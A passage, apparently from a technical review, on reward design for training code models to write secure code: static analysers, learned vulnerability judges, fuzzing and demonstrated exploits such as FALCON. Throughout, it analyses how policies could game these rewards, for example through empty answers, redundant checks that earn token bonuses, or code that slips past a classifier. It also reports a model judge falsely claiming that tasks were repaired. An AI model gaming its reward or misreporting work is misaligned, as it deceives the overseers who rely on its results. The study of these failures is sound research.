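This rule still leaves an incentive to refuse. If the policy's code for a request would be clean less than 80% of the time, refusing earns a higher average reward. The finished model did not become less helpful, though. Liu and colleagues wrote a set of harmless coding requests to test for needless refusals, and the 14-billion-parameter version answered 97.3% of them with secure code, up from 83.9% before training.

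The security gain varied by benchmark. On CyberSecEval, which the team scored with CodeGuru itself, the 14-billion-parameter model's share of secure code rose from 64.9% to 76.6%. On CodeLMSec, which uses CodeQL, it rose from 39.6% to 98.4%, so the model had learned more than how to satisfy one tool. On the Python tasks of CWEval, which also tests whether the code works, the score rose only from 48% to 52%. The supervised stage had already produced that gain, and reinforcement learning added nothing measurable. The CWEval scores mostly move in steps of four points, which suggests there are only about 25 tasks, so a small improvement could have gone unnoticed.

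The main PurpCode model, with 32 billion parameters, shows a similar split. It beat Claude Sonnet 4 by 80.8% to 67.9% on CyberSecEval but lost by 48% to 76% on CWEval. Liu and colleagues attribute the low CWEval score to weaker general coding ability.

### Analysers as judges of security

Tessa and colleagues hypothesize that training against analysers teaches models to avoid surface patterns instead of reasoning about security. They also object to scoring security separately from function, and cite SVEN, a method whose score fell from 71.91% to 29.14% when its code had to work as well as be secure.

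Lunghi and colleagues compared a static analyser's results with independent assessments of security. On the RiskyPy benchmark, they tried four ways of passing the analyser's alerts to each of three models, and compared each of the 12 combinations with the model's unaided code. The share of programs that worked and drew no alerts rose significantly in all 12, by between 12.3 and 48.4 percentage points. When GPT-5.1 judged security instead, the share of programs that worked and were secure rose significantly in only 2 of the 12. The judge is an imperfect measure of security, since two human experts agreed with each other on only 33 of 50 programs. But on two further benchmarks, which use security tests and live attacks, none of the four methods produced a significant gain.

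The alerts were poor evidence. Lunghi and colleagues report how often Semgrep or Bandit flagged the working programs that DeepSeek-V4.1-flash wrote without guidance. Their figures are enough to calculate *J*, the gap between the two flagging rates.

| Benchmark | Insecure programs flagged | Secure programs flagged | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 4.2% | 2.3% | 0.02 |
| BaxBench | 32.4% | 35.7% | −0.03 |
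| RiskyPy | 93.8% | 86.1% | 0.08 |

In Rad and colleagues' idealised model of GRPO, a reward based on these alerts would improve security very slowly on SecEvalPlus and RiskyPy, and would slightly favour insecure programs on BaxBench. The researchers chose two of these benchmarks because they are hard for analysers. Alerts are rare on SecEvalPlus's tasks, and the most frequent alert on BaxBench contradicts the task. A detector made for the weaknesses in its own training tasks, like ReaL's, may do much better, but ReaL's published scores don't include the independent check needed to calculate the detector's *J*.

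### Coverage, speed and code that does not compile

Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) object that static analysers cover too few weaknesses, run too slowly and often need code that compiles. They propose a learned judge instead in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*.

Slow analysis seems to be a solvable problem, at least for some tools. Liu and colleagues found that much of the delay came from restarting the analyser for every answer. When they grouped many answers as if they were one project, CodeGuru checked thousands in less than a minute.

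The need for compilable code matters little in Python, which has no separate compilation step, and ReaL, SecureCodeRL and PurpCode all used Python for their security training. It is a bigger problem in C and C++, where a training task may ask for a single function that can't compile without the rest of its project. An agent working in a complete repository would avoid this problem if the project builds.

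Limited coverage is the hardest objection to answer. Liu and colleagues count 943 weaknesses in MITRE's catalogue, far more than CodeGuru's 131 detectors or ReaL's 18 CWEs can cover, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their detectors need to cover more. Writing more rules will help with flaws that have a recognisable form in the code, but much less with flaws that depend on something outside the code, such as which customers may see which orders. ReaL's list includes missing authorisation and exposed information, but a general rule can't check code against an access policy that nobody has written down.

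## Learned judges of vulnerable code as a reward

A learned judge is a model trained on labelled examples of vulnerable and repaired code to classify whether a new program contains a violation. It can assess code that doesn't compile, but it has no written rules, unlike an analyser, so nobody can look up the rule behind a wrong verdict. The judge stays fixed while the policy trains, whereas a trained opponent changes in response to the policy. The policy can therefore exploit the judge's blind spots throughout training.

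### Making tasks from known vulnerabilities

SecCoderX, the training method of Wu and colleagues, starts from public datasets of vulnerable code, which mostly come from security fixes on GitHub. An entry typically contains a piece of code before and after the fix, with the CWE of the weakness. Reinforcement learning needs requests that would lead a programmer to write such code, and the entries don't include them.

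Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the programming tasks in two steps. For each vulnerable snippet, it first proposed five software projects where similar code might occur, or ten for rarer weaknesses. For each selected project, it then wrote a task, in a randomly chosen language, that would make the weakness easy to introduce by mistake. It was instructed not to mention the weakness or ask for unsafe code.

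One of the snippets was a C function that mishandles links in a file system (CWE-59). Gemini turned it into a task set on a server that builds software. The task calls for a Python function that creates a folder for the results and makes sure the folder lies inside the workspace. A programmer who checks only the text of the path could overlook a link that leads outside the workspace. The finished set has about 24,000 tasks covering 24 CWEs and five languages.

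### Training the judge

The judge started as Qwen3-8B, a general model with 8 billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote analyses of labelled code snippets, explaining what the code does, which weaknesses are plausible and whether each is present. Wu and colleagues trained the judge to imitate about 37,000 of these analyses, then trained it with GRPO on further labelled code, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

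The judge also receives the CWE that the task was meant to provoke, so it mainly has to check for that weakness instead of searching for any kind. The CWE is known in advance because Gemini built each task around one.

Across four detection benchmarks, the judge averages 59.37% precision (the share of flagged programs that are vulnerable) and 81.20% recall (the share of vulnerable programs that it flags). Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, averages 67.90%, slightly above GPT-4.1's 66.34%. Without the CWE hint, the judge's F1 falls to 63.98%.

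Because the GRPO stage rewards only the verdict, the judge can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Wu and colleagues present one C++ function as a success because the trained judge correctly calls it vulnerable and the original Qwen3-8B does not. The judge explains that the code writes to memory before it checks the index, but in the code as printed, the check comes first.

### Length and structure in place of tests

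During training, a program earns 2 for security if the judge finds no weakness and 0 if it finds one. On its own, this reward would encourage empty answers, as the first rewards in ReaL and PurpCode did. Unit tests would prevent that, but Wu and colleagues considered good tests too expensive to write for so many varied tasks. They also decided against using models to judge whether the code works, because commercial models cost too much and open ones were unreliable.

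They used two substitutes, both of which compare the new program with the answer the model gave before training. The length reward *l* is 1 if the new program is between 30% shorter and 50% longer, counted in lines. It is −0.5 if the program is between 30% and 50% shorter, and −2 for any larger change in either direction. The similarity score *s*, from 0 to 1, compares the programs' syntax trees, which represent how statements and expressions nest. With *v* for the security reward and *f* for a point awarded for correct formatting, the total is

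*r* = *f* + *v* + *l* + *v* · *l* · (1 + *s*).

The last term adds a large bonus for secure code that stays close to the original. The table applies the formula to some invented cases, all correctly formatted.

| Program | *v* | *l* | *s* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged secure, usual length | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 7.6 |
| Judged vulnerable, usual length | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Judged secure, 40% shorter | 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
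| Empty | 2 | −2 | 0 | −3 |
| Judged secure, 60% longer | 2 | −2 | 0.8 | −6.2 |

The formula discourages empty code, but it also penalises some good repairs. If a ten-line function needs six more lines of checks, the secure version gets a lower reward than an empty answer and a much lower one than the vulnerable original. Its similarity to the original lowers the reward further, because the formula multiplies similarity by a negative length reward. A policy would also lose reward for replacing a long home-made parser with a short call to a trusted library. Wu and colleagues chose the limits on the grounds that most security fixes add a moderate amount of code, which is reasonable for typical fixes but not for all of them.

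The substitutes can also reward code that doesn't work. The tree comparison ignores the names of variables and functions, so a program that calls the wrong function may look identical to one that calls the right one. The original answer may be wrong too, and a policy that stays close to its old answers will tend to keep their bugs. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder scored only about 60% on CWEval's functional tests.

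Evidence from ordinary programming tasks suggests that similarity is a weak reward by itself. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained four models to write code resembling a reference solution and tested whether their programs worked. In 20 comparisons (four models on five benchmarks), the trained model scored below the untrained one in ten and above it in nine. Ouyang and colleagues recommend similarity only as an auxiliary signal. SecCoderX uses it that way, but to keep a model from drifting rather than to teach it correct solutions.

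### The gain in Effective Safety Rate

Wu and colleagues' main result is a gain of about 10% in Effective Safety Rate (ESR). Each program receives a functional score between 0 and 1, which counts only if the program is secure, and ESR is the average over all tasks:

ESR = (1/*N*) Σ *fᵢ* · *sᵢ*,

where *fᵢ* is the functional score of program *i*, and *sᵢ* is 1 if the program is secure and 0 if not. A secure program that passes three of four functional tests adds 0.75 to the sum, whereas Func-Sec@1 would give it nothing.

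This evaluation did not use SecCoderX's judge, so ESR is a held-out measure, unlike ReaL's joint score. The quality of ESR as a measure differs between the two benchmarks. CWEval uses tests for both function and security. CyberSecEval has its own checker for security but no functional tests, so Gemini 2.5 Flash graded function from 0 to 5. The table shows ESR in per cent before and after training.

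| Model | CyberSecEval | CWEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, 7 billion | 20.96 → 25.81 | 18.96 → 18.07 | 19.96 → 21.94 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion | 26.49 → 29.50 | 30.39 → 34.31 | 28.44 → 31.91 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 31.98 → 37.32 | 32.91 → 34.31 | 32.45 → 35.82 |

The 10% is a relative gain, and in absolute terms the average rose by 2.0 to 3.5 percentage points. For two of the three models, most of the gain came from CyberSecEval, where programs did not have to pass functional tests. On CWEval, CodeLlama got slightly worse, and the larger Qwen model gained 1.4 points, which amounts to fewer than two of the benchmark's 119 tasks. That Qwen model's functional score on CWEval also fell, from 60.17% to 56.09%, although it improved on two general programming benchmarks.

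The comparison with earlier methods is more favourable. SafeCoder fine-tunes models on examples of secure code, and ProSec trains them to prefer secure programs over vulnerable ones. In Wu and colleagues' tests, these methods lowered average ESR by a relative 14% to 54%, mainly because the trained models' code worked less well. For one of the three models, Wu and colleagues had to reproduce ProSec using training data prepared for a different model. Model size still mattered more than any of this training. Without it, a Qwen2.5-Coder with 14 billion parameters scored 41.83%, above every model in the table.

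Wu and colleagues also removed parts of the reward one at a time for the larger Qwen model. Without the similarity score, function fell by 5.55 points, but safety rose by 1.97 and ESR by 0.54. The score therefore helped preserve function but made the code somewhat less secure, which would be expected if it discouraged repairs that change a program's structure. Removing the length reward lowered ESR by 2.30 points, almost entirely because security got worse. Function improved slightly, so the model evidently didn't start writing empty code, perhaps because the similarity score still discouraged it.

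### What a precision of 59% means in training

A precision of 59.37% means that about four in ten of the judge's objections are wrong. But precision also depends on how common vulnerable code is, so it doesn't directly show how well a judge works as a reward. *J*, the gap between the two flagging rates, is more useful for that.

If half the programs in a test set are vulnerable, a judge with SecCoderX's average precision and recall would flag 81% of the vulnerable programs and about 56% of the clean ones, so *J* is about 0.26. That share of clean programs flagged is high but not unusual, since Le and colleagues found that three general-purpose models reading source code flagged 37% to 51% of secure cases. In Rad and colleagues' idealised model of GRPO, a reward based only on such verdicts would still improve security, though when half the attempts are vulnerable it would do so a little over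 a quarter as fast as a reward from a perfect judge.

As the policy improves, a growing share of the penalties falls on clean code. If only 20% of rollouts were vulnerable, the same judge would have the same *J* but a precision of about 27%, so nearly three in four of its penalties would be for harmless habits rather than real flaws.

The average also hides large differences between benchmarks. On PrimeVul, a collection of C and C++ code from real projects, the judge's precision was 50.29% and its recall 80.69%. If half of that code is vulnerable, as in the dataset's paired version, the judge also flagged about 80% of the clean functions, and *J* is only about 0.01. The paired version includes each vulnerable function with its repaired counterpart, and the two may differ by a few lines. GRPO poses a similar problem because it compares several attempts at the same task, and the similarity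 score draws those attempts towards the same original. A judge that recognises risky-looking code but can't tell whether it has been fixed is little help in comparing such attempts.

Training with SecCoderX's judge nevertheless raised the larger Qwen model's average safety rate from 47.57% to 54.03%. When Wu and colleagues removed the judge's verdict from the reward, the rate reached only 48.08%, so nearly all the improvement depended on the verdict. The judge may be more accurate on short, self-contained programs than on functions taken from large projects.

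Systematic errors in a judge are more dangerous than random ones. Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2026), in *SecCodePRM*, found that the vulnerable examples in two widely used datasets were on average about three times as long as the secure ones. A judge trained on such data could learn to treat length as a sign of vulnerability, and a policy could then earn a higher reward by writing less code. Yu and colleagues therefore excluded both datasets from training.

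Judges can be unreliable even on questions that running the code could settle. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined a related task, in which a language model decided whether a new test would block a known wrong solution. It reports that 30 of the 61 positive verdicts that execution could check were wrong.

### Rewarding individual tokens

SecCoderX gives each program a single score, although the program's security may depend on one condition. GRPO normally gives every token (a word or fragment of a word) in an attempt the same credit. If ten of a function's 300 tokens make it safe, the update reinforces the other 290 just as strongly.

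*Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces SRCode, a method that tries to assign credit more precisely. A much larger model, Qwen3-Coder with 480 billion parameters, acts as a fixed judge. It lists the tokens that implement a safeguard, such as a bounds check, and each earns a bonus of 0.2. If the program is vulnerable, the judge also sets a penalty according to severity. SRCode spreads this penalty evenly over all the tokens because many vulnerabilities consist of something missing, which can't be traced to a particular token. A separate reward model supplies the rest of the score.

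Under the published settings, the total penalty is at most 0.2, so a single approved token cancels it. A vulnerable program with ten approved tokens would gain 2 in bonuses and lose at most 0.2, which could encourage a policy to add redundant checks without fixing the flaw.

The held-out results are encouraging, though. On CWEval's C and C++ tasks, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder started with a Func-Sec@1 of 28.9%. Supervised training alone raised this to 32.7%, adding ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it to 30.8%, and the version with token rewards reached 38.5%. Judging by the steps between scores, there were probably 52 tasks, so the token rewards made a difference of about four tasks compared with ordinary reinforcement learning.

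One task shows what a model can learn from the extra detail. The function had to return −1 when it received an invalid array index, without ending the program. The model trained with ordinary rewards wrote code that checked the index but shut down the whole program if it was invalid, so anyone could interrupt the service by sending a bad index. The SRCode model's code made the same check and returned −1. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that such learning depends on the judge's own knowledge of security.

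### Scoring code as the model writes it

A process reward model scores the intermediate steps of an attempt as well as the end result. Yu and colleagues' SecCodePRM, a version for code security, treats each block of code between blank lines as a step, after some tidying. To label the blocks, they compared vulnerable functions with their repaired versions and labelled a block vulnerable if the repair changed it and secure otherwise. For datasets without such pairs, they used coarser labels, some from static analysers.

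For each step, the model estimates the probability that the code is secure and subtracts the probability that it is vulnerable, which gives a score *rᵢ* between −1 and 1. The score for the program is a weighted average,

*R* = Σ *wᵢrᵢ*, with *wᵢ* proportional to exp(−*rᵢ*/τ),

where τ controls how strongly the riskiest steps dominate. Suppose three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and −0.8. Their ordinary average is 0.33, which looks safe. With τ = 1, the last step receives 73% of the weight and *R* is about −0.35, so one bad step can condemn a program that is otherwise fine.

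In their paper, Yu and colleagues used SecCodePRM to choose among 20 candidates that existing models produced for each CWEval task. They didn't train a code-writing model on its scores. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Func-Sec@1 was 42.86% with SecCodePRM, compared with 32.65% when they ranked candidates by the model's own probabilities. A process reward model without security training reached 38.66%, so a large part of the gain came from choosing better code in general. For a 30-billion-parameter model, Func-Sec@1 was 54.62% with SecCodePRM, 41.64% with the model's own probabilities and 47.90% with the reward model that had no security training.

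As a detector, SecCodePRM classified 96.83% of functions correctly on the paired PrimeVul test, but only 72% on part of SVEN, a smaller collection whose labels people checked. The gap suggests that some of what it learned is specific to PrimeVul. Judging unfinished code is harder still, and on SVEN it found 55.97% of the vulnerable steps, while 45.45% of the steps it flagged were vulnerable.

Choosing among 20 candidates also puts much less pressure on a judge than training does, because the model that produces the candidates has never adapted to the judge's mistakes. When Le and colleagues used SecCodePRM as a training reward, the policies learned to score well on it but had worse held-out results than policies trained with rewards based on demonstrated exploits.

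## Fuzzing as a source of reward

Static analysers and learned judges estimate from the code what a program might do. Fuzzing runs the program on many automatically generated inputs to provoke a failure. If the program crashes, anyone can run the same input again to reproduce the crash, so the evidence doesn't depend on a rule or a model's estimate. This seems to make fuzzing a good source of reward for models that write code, but researchers have used reinforcement learning mainly to train fuzzers, and hardly ever to train a model on the results of fuzzing its code.

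### How coverage guides the search

Purely random inputs usually miss a flaw that few inputs trigger. A coverage-guided fuzzer improves the odds by recording which parts of the program each input reaches. *CovRL* (Eom, Jeong and Kwon, 2024) describes the usual loop. The tester first instruments the program, adding instructions that record which code runs. The fuzzer then takes an example input, called a seed, from a queue and mutates it, perhaps by changing a byte or splicing in part of another seed. It runs the program on the mutated input and compares the code reached with a record of all the code reached so far. If the input reached new code, the fuzzer adds it to the queue as a seed.

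Suppose a program crashes only on files that begin with four particular bytes, and checks those bytes one at a time. A random file has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of starting with them. A coverage-guided fuzzer detects new code running as soon as the first byte is right, keeps that file and mutates it further. If each mutation sets one of the four bytes to a random value, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting the next byte right, so the fuzzer finds all four in about 4,000 runs on average.

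This works only if partial progress produces new coverage. In the customer lookup, every name runs the same two lines. The code that treats an apostrophe differently is inside the database, so the tester would have to instrument the database as well.

### Sanitizers and silent memory errors

When a C program reads past the end of an array, it often uses whatever is next in memory and keeps running. The user may notice nothing wrong, and the fuzzer does not detect the error. A sanitizer exposes such errors by adding checks during compilation that stop the program with an error report when they fail. Eom and colleagues built their test programs with AddressSanitizer, which checks for invalid memory accesses.

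Sanitizer reports are precise enough to serve as proof of a vulnerability. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025) describes their use in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and repair vulnerabilities. To prove a vulnerability, a system must supply an input that triggers a sanitizer error in a harness, a small program that feeds inputs to the code under test.

### Failures that crash nothing

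If an online shop doesn't check permissions, a fuzzer could request another customer's order, receive it and record a successful run. This is the oracle problem, where the input exposes the flaw but no check identifies the response as wrong.

The problem limits fuzzing on the tasks where agents most need help. Fuzzers with sanitizers are well suited to finding memory errors, but they need an access policy to recognise exposed information. Agents almost always failed on tasks involving exposed information in Wu, Ge and colleagues' benchmark.

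Some failures are also harmless. A Python function may correctly reject malformed input by raising an exception, which stops the program with an error if nothing catches it. A reward that treated every such stop as a flaw would teach a policy to accept bad input. In FALCON, as Le and colleagues describe it, the crash check counts memory errors and sanitizer aborts, while later checks handle exceptions that the attack script catches.

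### Comparing programs and checking properties

Differential fuzzing runs two programs on the same inputs and looks for differences, so nobody has to know the right answer in advance. *DIFUZZI* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) automates this for Python and Java. A language model writes a generator that turns the fuzzer's raw bytes into valid inputs. The tool then compares a candidate with a reference program until it has tried 1,000 distinct inputs or 60 seconds have passed. The score is the share of inputs on which the two programs behave alike.

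On 500 pairs of programs, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with results from the benchmarks' own test suites, compared with 0.86 for the best of three language-model judges. When the candidate was an independently written solution that behaved differently from the reference, the tool found a difference in 92% of cases. It missed the rest even though its inputs covered an average of 96% of the branches in the Python references and 99% in the Java ones.

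The method needs a secure reference. In SusVibes, the original human code contained the vulnerability, so a candidate with the same flaw could match it perfectly. DIFUZZI compares only return values and printed output, so it would not detect that a candidate had overwritten a file.

A stated property can replace the reference. For the customer lookup, a tester could require every returned row to carry the name the user typed. This check would catch an injection that returned other people's rows, if the fuzzer found one. But someone has to write the property, as with the specification for a proof.

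### Training a fuzzer to find bugs

Eom and colleagues' CovRL-Fuzz trains a language model to mutate JavaScript programs, which are used to test the JavaScript engines in browsers and other software. The system hides parts of a seed program, and the model fills the gaps. When the researchers replaced random mutation with language models that lacked this training, some of the models produced fewer errors but reached 12% to 16% less of the code in V8, Google's engine. The researchers suspect that the models' predictions were too conventional.

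CovRL-Fuzz therefore rewards coverage. A mutated program gets −1 for a syntax error and −0.5 for other errors, such as using an undefined variable. A program that runs without error gets a positive reward of up to 1, which is higher when the program reaches code that few earlier inputs reached. PPO updates the model's weights about every two and a half hours.

In 24-hour trials on V8, CovRL-Fuzz covered 78,729 edges (transitions between pieces of code), compared with 46,522 for the best rival. It found 48 security-related bugs across several engines, 39 of them previously unknown. A later survey, *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), gives the totals as 58 and 50.

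Two other systems, both from 2022, are called RLF. One, by Su and colleagues, tests smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reports that this system's reward combines coverage with the discovery of vulnerabilities. The other, by Liang and Xiao, steers a fuzzer towards chosen parts of a program using deep Q-learning, which estimates the value of each available action.

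In all of these systems, the program under test stays the same and the fuzzer improves. The fuzzer loses a possible reward when it misses a bug. But if a code writer is rewarded when fuzzing finds nothing, it receives the full reward even when the fuzzer has missed a bug in its code.

### The missing studies of code writers

Most research concerns the first use. In the systematic review *Reinforcement Learning for Software Vulnerability Analysis*, Caro Vásquez, Figueroa Flores and Marquez Ortega (2026) found 21 studies published between 2019 and 2026. Fifteen concerned guided fuzzing and three trained models to detect vulnerabilities; one of those three studies also located the vulnerable statements. None trained a model to write the programs under test. This is partly because the review searched for work on vulnerability analysis and testing, and excluded work that dealt only with repair.

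Masud and colleagues' survey is more informative because it covers code generation and repair as well as testing, in more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025. The code-writing models it describes learned from test results, similarity to reference solutions or learned judges. Fuzzing appears only where the model being trained is the fuzzer. Neither review describes a model rewarded for writing code in which fuzzing finds no failures, so there is little or no direct evidence about how well such a reward works. Training test-writing models against code-writing models is a separate practice, as is using fuzzing to repair training environments.

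Fuzzing would be a natural source of reward for translating C to Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors, because the original C program can serve as the reference. Researchers already fuzz such translations. The system in *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025) runs both versions until it finds a difference or reaches a time limit, and puts any difference into a new prompt for the model. *Adversarial Agent Collaboration for Correctness Improvements of C to Safe Rust Translation* (2025) adds an agent that keeps adapting the fuzzer to expose mismatches. *Towards Reliable C-to-Rust Translation with Rule-Guided Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used GRPO to update a translator's weights, but the reward came from compilation, the share of tests passed and a learned judge of the model's reasoning.

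### AutoSafeCoder and SAFuzz

Two systems fuzz general model-written code, but neither updates the weights of the model that writes it. The older one, *AutoSafeCoder* (Nunez, Jha and colleagues, 2024), uses three GPT-4o agents. One writes Python code, one reviews it for weaknesses, and one fuzzes it. The fuzzing agent prompts GPT-4o for sensible starting inputs and mutates them according to their type, such as by raising a number or shuffling the characters in a string. After up to 150 rounds, it reports any crashes to the coding agent, which revises the program.

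On 121 security-related tasks, the analyser Bandit flagged 59 of GPT-4o's programs and 44 of AutoSafeCoder's. Fuzzing probably contributed little to that difference. The fuzzing agent processed only 65 programs, partly because others had incompatible dependencies. Sixty never crashed, and the system repaired the other five. Bandit doesn't run code, so its counts can't show whether those repairs made the programs safer. On HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, the share of correct solutions fell from 90.85% to 87.80%.

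SAFuzz (Yang, Inani and colleagues, 2026) tests solutions to algorithmic problems. A language model writes a harness for each program, with oracles for four kinds of failure: crashes, timeouts, numerical overflow, and different outputs for the same input. The only model SAFuzz trains is a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. It predicts which programs contain bugs, so the system can skip those that look safe and spend longer testing the others.

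Yang and colleagues evaluated the method on 576 programs, 336 of which were buggy according to the official tests. Fixed fuzzing gave every program the same time limit. GreenFuzz, an earlier method, also skips programs that look safe, but uses only measures such as length and complexity to decide which ones do. The last column shows the average time per program across all 576.

| Method | Buggy programs found | Total minutes | Seconds per program |
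|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fuzzing | 245 (72.9%) | 336.5 | 35 |
| GreenFuzz | 232 (69.1%) | 242.9 | 25 |
| SAFuzz | 226 (67.3%) | 141.3 | 15 |
| SAFuzz with generated unit tests | 267 (79.5%) | 148.1 | 15 |

Fixed fuzzing classified 76.7% of all programs correctly, which implies that it also flagged about 43 of the 240 clean ones. Its *J*, the rate at which it flagged buggy programs minus the rate at which it flagged clean ones, is therefore about 0.55. That is much higher than the estimate of 0.26 for SecCoderX's judge, but the tasks are not comparable. The bugs in the fuzzed programs were mostly problems such as slow algorithms, overflows and faulty logic, and half the prompts deliberately asked for them.

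SAFuzz's time savings would also carry a risk in training. The classifier skipped 33 buggy programs. If every skipped program earned the full reward, a policy could learn to write buggy code that the classifier skips.

### The cost of fuzzing every rollout

A training run has to score far more programs than these evaluations did. Suppose each update uses 64 tasks with eight attempts at each. At 35 seconds per program, fuzzing the 512 attempts takes about five hours of machine time, and a thousand updates take about 5,000 hours. Running machines in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total machine time. That total may also rise as the policy improves, because a fuzzer can stop at the first failure but must use its whole time limit on a program that never fails.

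Even ordinary tests slow training down. Ouyang and colleagues found that replacing test execution with static checks cut training time by up to half for some models. A fuzzing campaign usually runs the program many more times than a test suite does.

Testers can save time by fuzzing once per task and reusing the inputs. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *PatchBench* to evaluate agents that repair vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects. They fuzzed each vulnerable project in two ten-minute stages, then ran every agent's patched version on the collected inputs. Repeating those stages for all 512 attempts in the example would take about 170 hours per update. Le and colleagues likewise prepared FALCON's attack scripts before training. However, inputs found by fuzzing one version of a program may not reach new faults in another.

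Reusing inputs also reduces random variation, which is considerable in fuzzing. Eom and colleagues ran each fuzzer five times for 24 hours and averaged the coverage. Rodríguez Béjar, Romera Paredes and Hernández-Ramos (2026), in *FunFuzz*, note that fuzzers driven by language models are also sensitive to their starting prompts and to random sampling. Because of such variation, equally flawed programs in a GRPO group can receive different rewards.

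### What a clean run supports

A fuzzing run without failures shows only that one fuzzer, with its particular seeds, harness and oracle, found nothing in the time allowed. The simple probability calculations for independent random tests don't strictly apply, because coverage-guided fuzzing bases each input on earlier ones.

Yang and colleagues tried limits from 2 to 90 seconds per program and found that the number of bugs detected levelled off as the limit increased. Fixed fuzzing still missed 91 of the 336 buggy programs. The researchers suggest that fuzzing mostly exposes failures such as crashes and timeouts, and largely misses wrong answers. That would explain why SAFuzz with unit tests found 41 more buggy programs than SAFuzz alone, while taking only about seven minutes longer.

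PatchBench shows that whether a patch passes depends heavily on the inputs and the oracle. On its 213 tasks, the three best agents stopped the original crash more than 97% of the time. When Shen and colleagues added crashing inputs found by fuzzing, 75.6% to 81.7% of the patches passed, and when they also required the program to behave correctly on harmless inputs, 56.8% to 59.2% did. Fuzzing that stayed close to the path of the original crash found a median of 33 new crashing inputs per vulnerability, compared with 4 for general fuzzing in the same time.

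A reward for the absence of crashes could encourage patches like one from an earlier benchmark, which removed a crash without fixing its cause. In mruby, an interpreter for the Ruby language, a compiler mistake meant that some long lists of arguments were not packed into an array. Later code then treated an ordinary value as the missing array and read invalid memory. The developers corrected the compiler. An agent instead added a check where the program had crashed, in a method for changing part of a string. This stopped the reported crash, but the corresponding method for arrays could still fail in the same way. Even in the string method, if the first argument was an array, the program treated it as the whole list and gave a wrong answer without crashing. A fuzzer that tested only the string method, with crashes as its oracle, would give this patch the same reward as the developers' repair.

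## Demonstrated exploits as a reward

Crashes don't reveal flaws like the online shop's missing permission check, so an exploit-based reward relies on attacks instead. A model or a person writes a script that attacks the program to cause a particular harm, and the program loses reward only if the attack visibly succeeds. The most detailed published example is FALCON, which Le and colleagues released in October 2026 and used both to repair code and to train models.

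### Attacks, crashes and predictions

Suppose a fuzzer, a model reading the code and an attacker examine the customer lookup. The fuzzer may send thousands of odd names and record some database errors, but not show whether any of them matters. The model may predict from the two lines of code that a hostile name would change the query. The attacker sends such a name and gets back other customers' rows, which shows that the program allows real harm.

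A demonstrated exploit is evidence of a flaw however the programmer wrote the code. Rules that inspect code without running it can be thrown off by small differences in how it is written. Peng and colleagues describe a CodeQL rule for programs that check whether a web address belongs to a trusted site. The rule caught two insecure checks, missed two others that differed only slightly, and flagged a secure one. CWEval's security tests run the program instead. Depending on the weakness, they measure how long the program takes, check for invalid memory accesses or inspect the data afterwards. Running code can also expose a judge's mistakes. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, a model judge reported that seven faulty training tasks had been repaired, but running the new tests showed that only one had.

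Developers already train models to find vulnerabilities by rewarding successful attacks. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how Xiaomi trained agents to reproduce known bugs in real software projects. Complex C and C++ projects can crash in dozens of ways, so agents were rewarded only if the crash matched the error type and location in the original bug report. Xiaomi decided against using a model as a judge because its verdict on the same input changed from run to run.

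Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) argue in *CWE-bench* that a working exploit proves a flaw exists, but a successful defence does not prove that the code has none. When the task is to repair a known vulnerability, the reward can at least start from an attack that used to work. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) notes that a computer can check whether the repaired project builds and whether the original attack still succeeds, so the result can serve as a reward. That system uses the results to improve the instructions and tools around a model, without changing the model's weights. When a model writes a new feature, there is no known attack to replay, so FALCON has to invent its own.

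### How FALCON attacks a program

FALCON selects the functions, methods and classes that the agent changed outside test files. For each of these targets, an attacker model writes five to ten short scripts, called probes. The attacker receives the public task description and the agent's changes, but not the project's tests. Each probe calls its target with a hostile input or in a hostile setting, such as a folder containing something the program should not open.

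A probe records what happens but contains no verdict or expected result. An ordinary security test would require the attacker to find a dangerous input and also know what the program should do with it. If the attacker were wrong about that, a sound program would fail the test. Le and colleagues therefore leave the verdict to a separate verifier.

Probes can still mislead the verifier. A probe might replace the function it is supposed to attack with its own version, or read a secret itself and then report a leak. FALCON checks each probe's text against nine rules and discards any that do this. It runs the rest one at a time in a sandbox, an isolated environment that intercepts attempts to contact the network or start other programs. After each probe, FALCON restores the project so that one probe can't affect the next.

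Each run produces a trace, which records the input, the returned value, any exceptions and side effects, and the sequence of function calls. Three further rules use the trace to confirm that the target ran and caused the reported event. Across six combinations of agent and model on SusVibes, the two sets of rules rejected 11.39% of 24,515 probes. The check of the probe's text before running rejected 2.05%, and the check of the trace rejected 9.35%, so most of the unusable probes were detected only after they ran.

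### From a trace to a verdict

The verifier first checks the trace for a crash caused by a memory error or a sanitizer. If it finds none, it applies 21 hand-written detectors, which cover 33 CWE identifiers. Each detector translates a CWE entry into something observable in a trace. The SQL injection detector fires if the hostile text appears inside the query that reaches the database, instead of arriving separately as a value. It would flag the customer lookup but not the parameterised version. For path traversal, a probe leaves a marked file outside the permitted folder, and the detector fires if the program reads, changes or returns that file.

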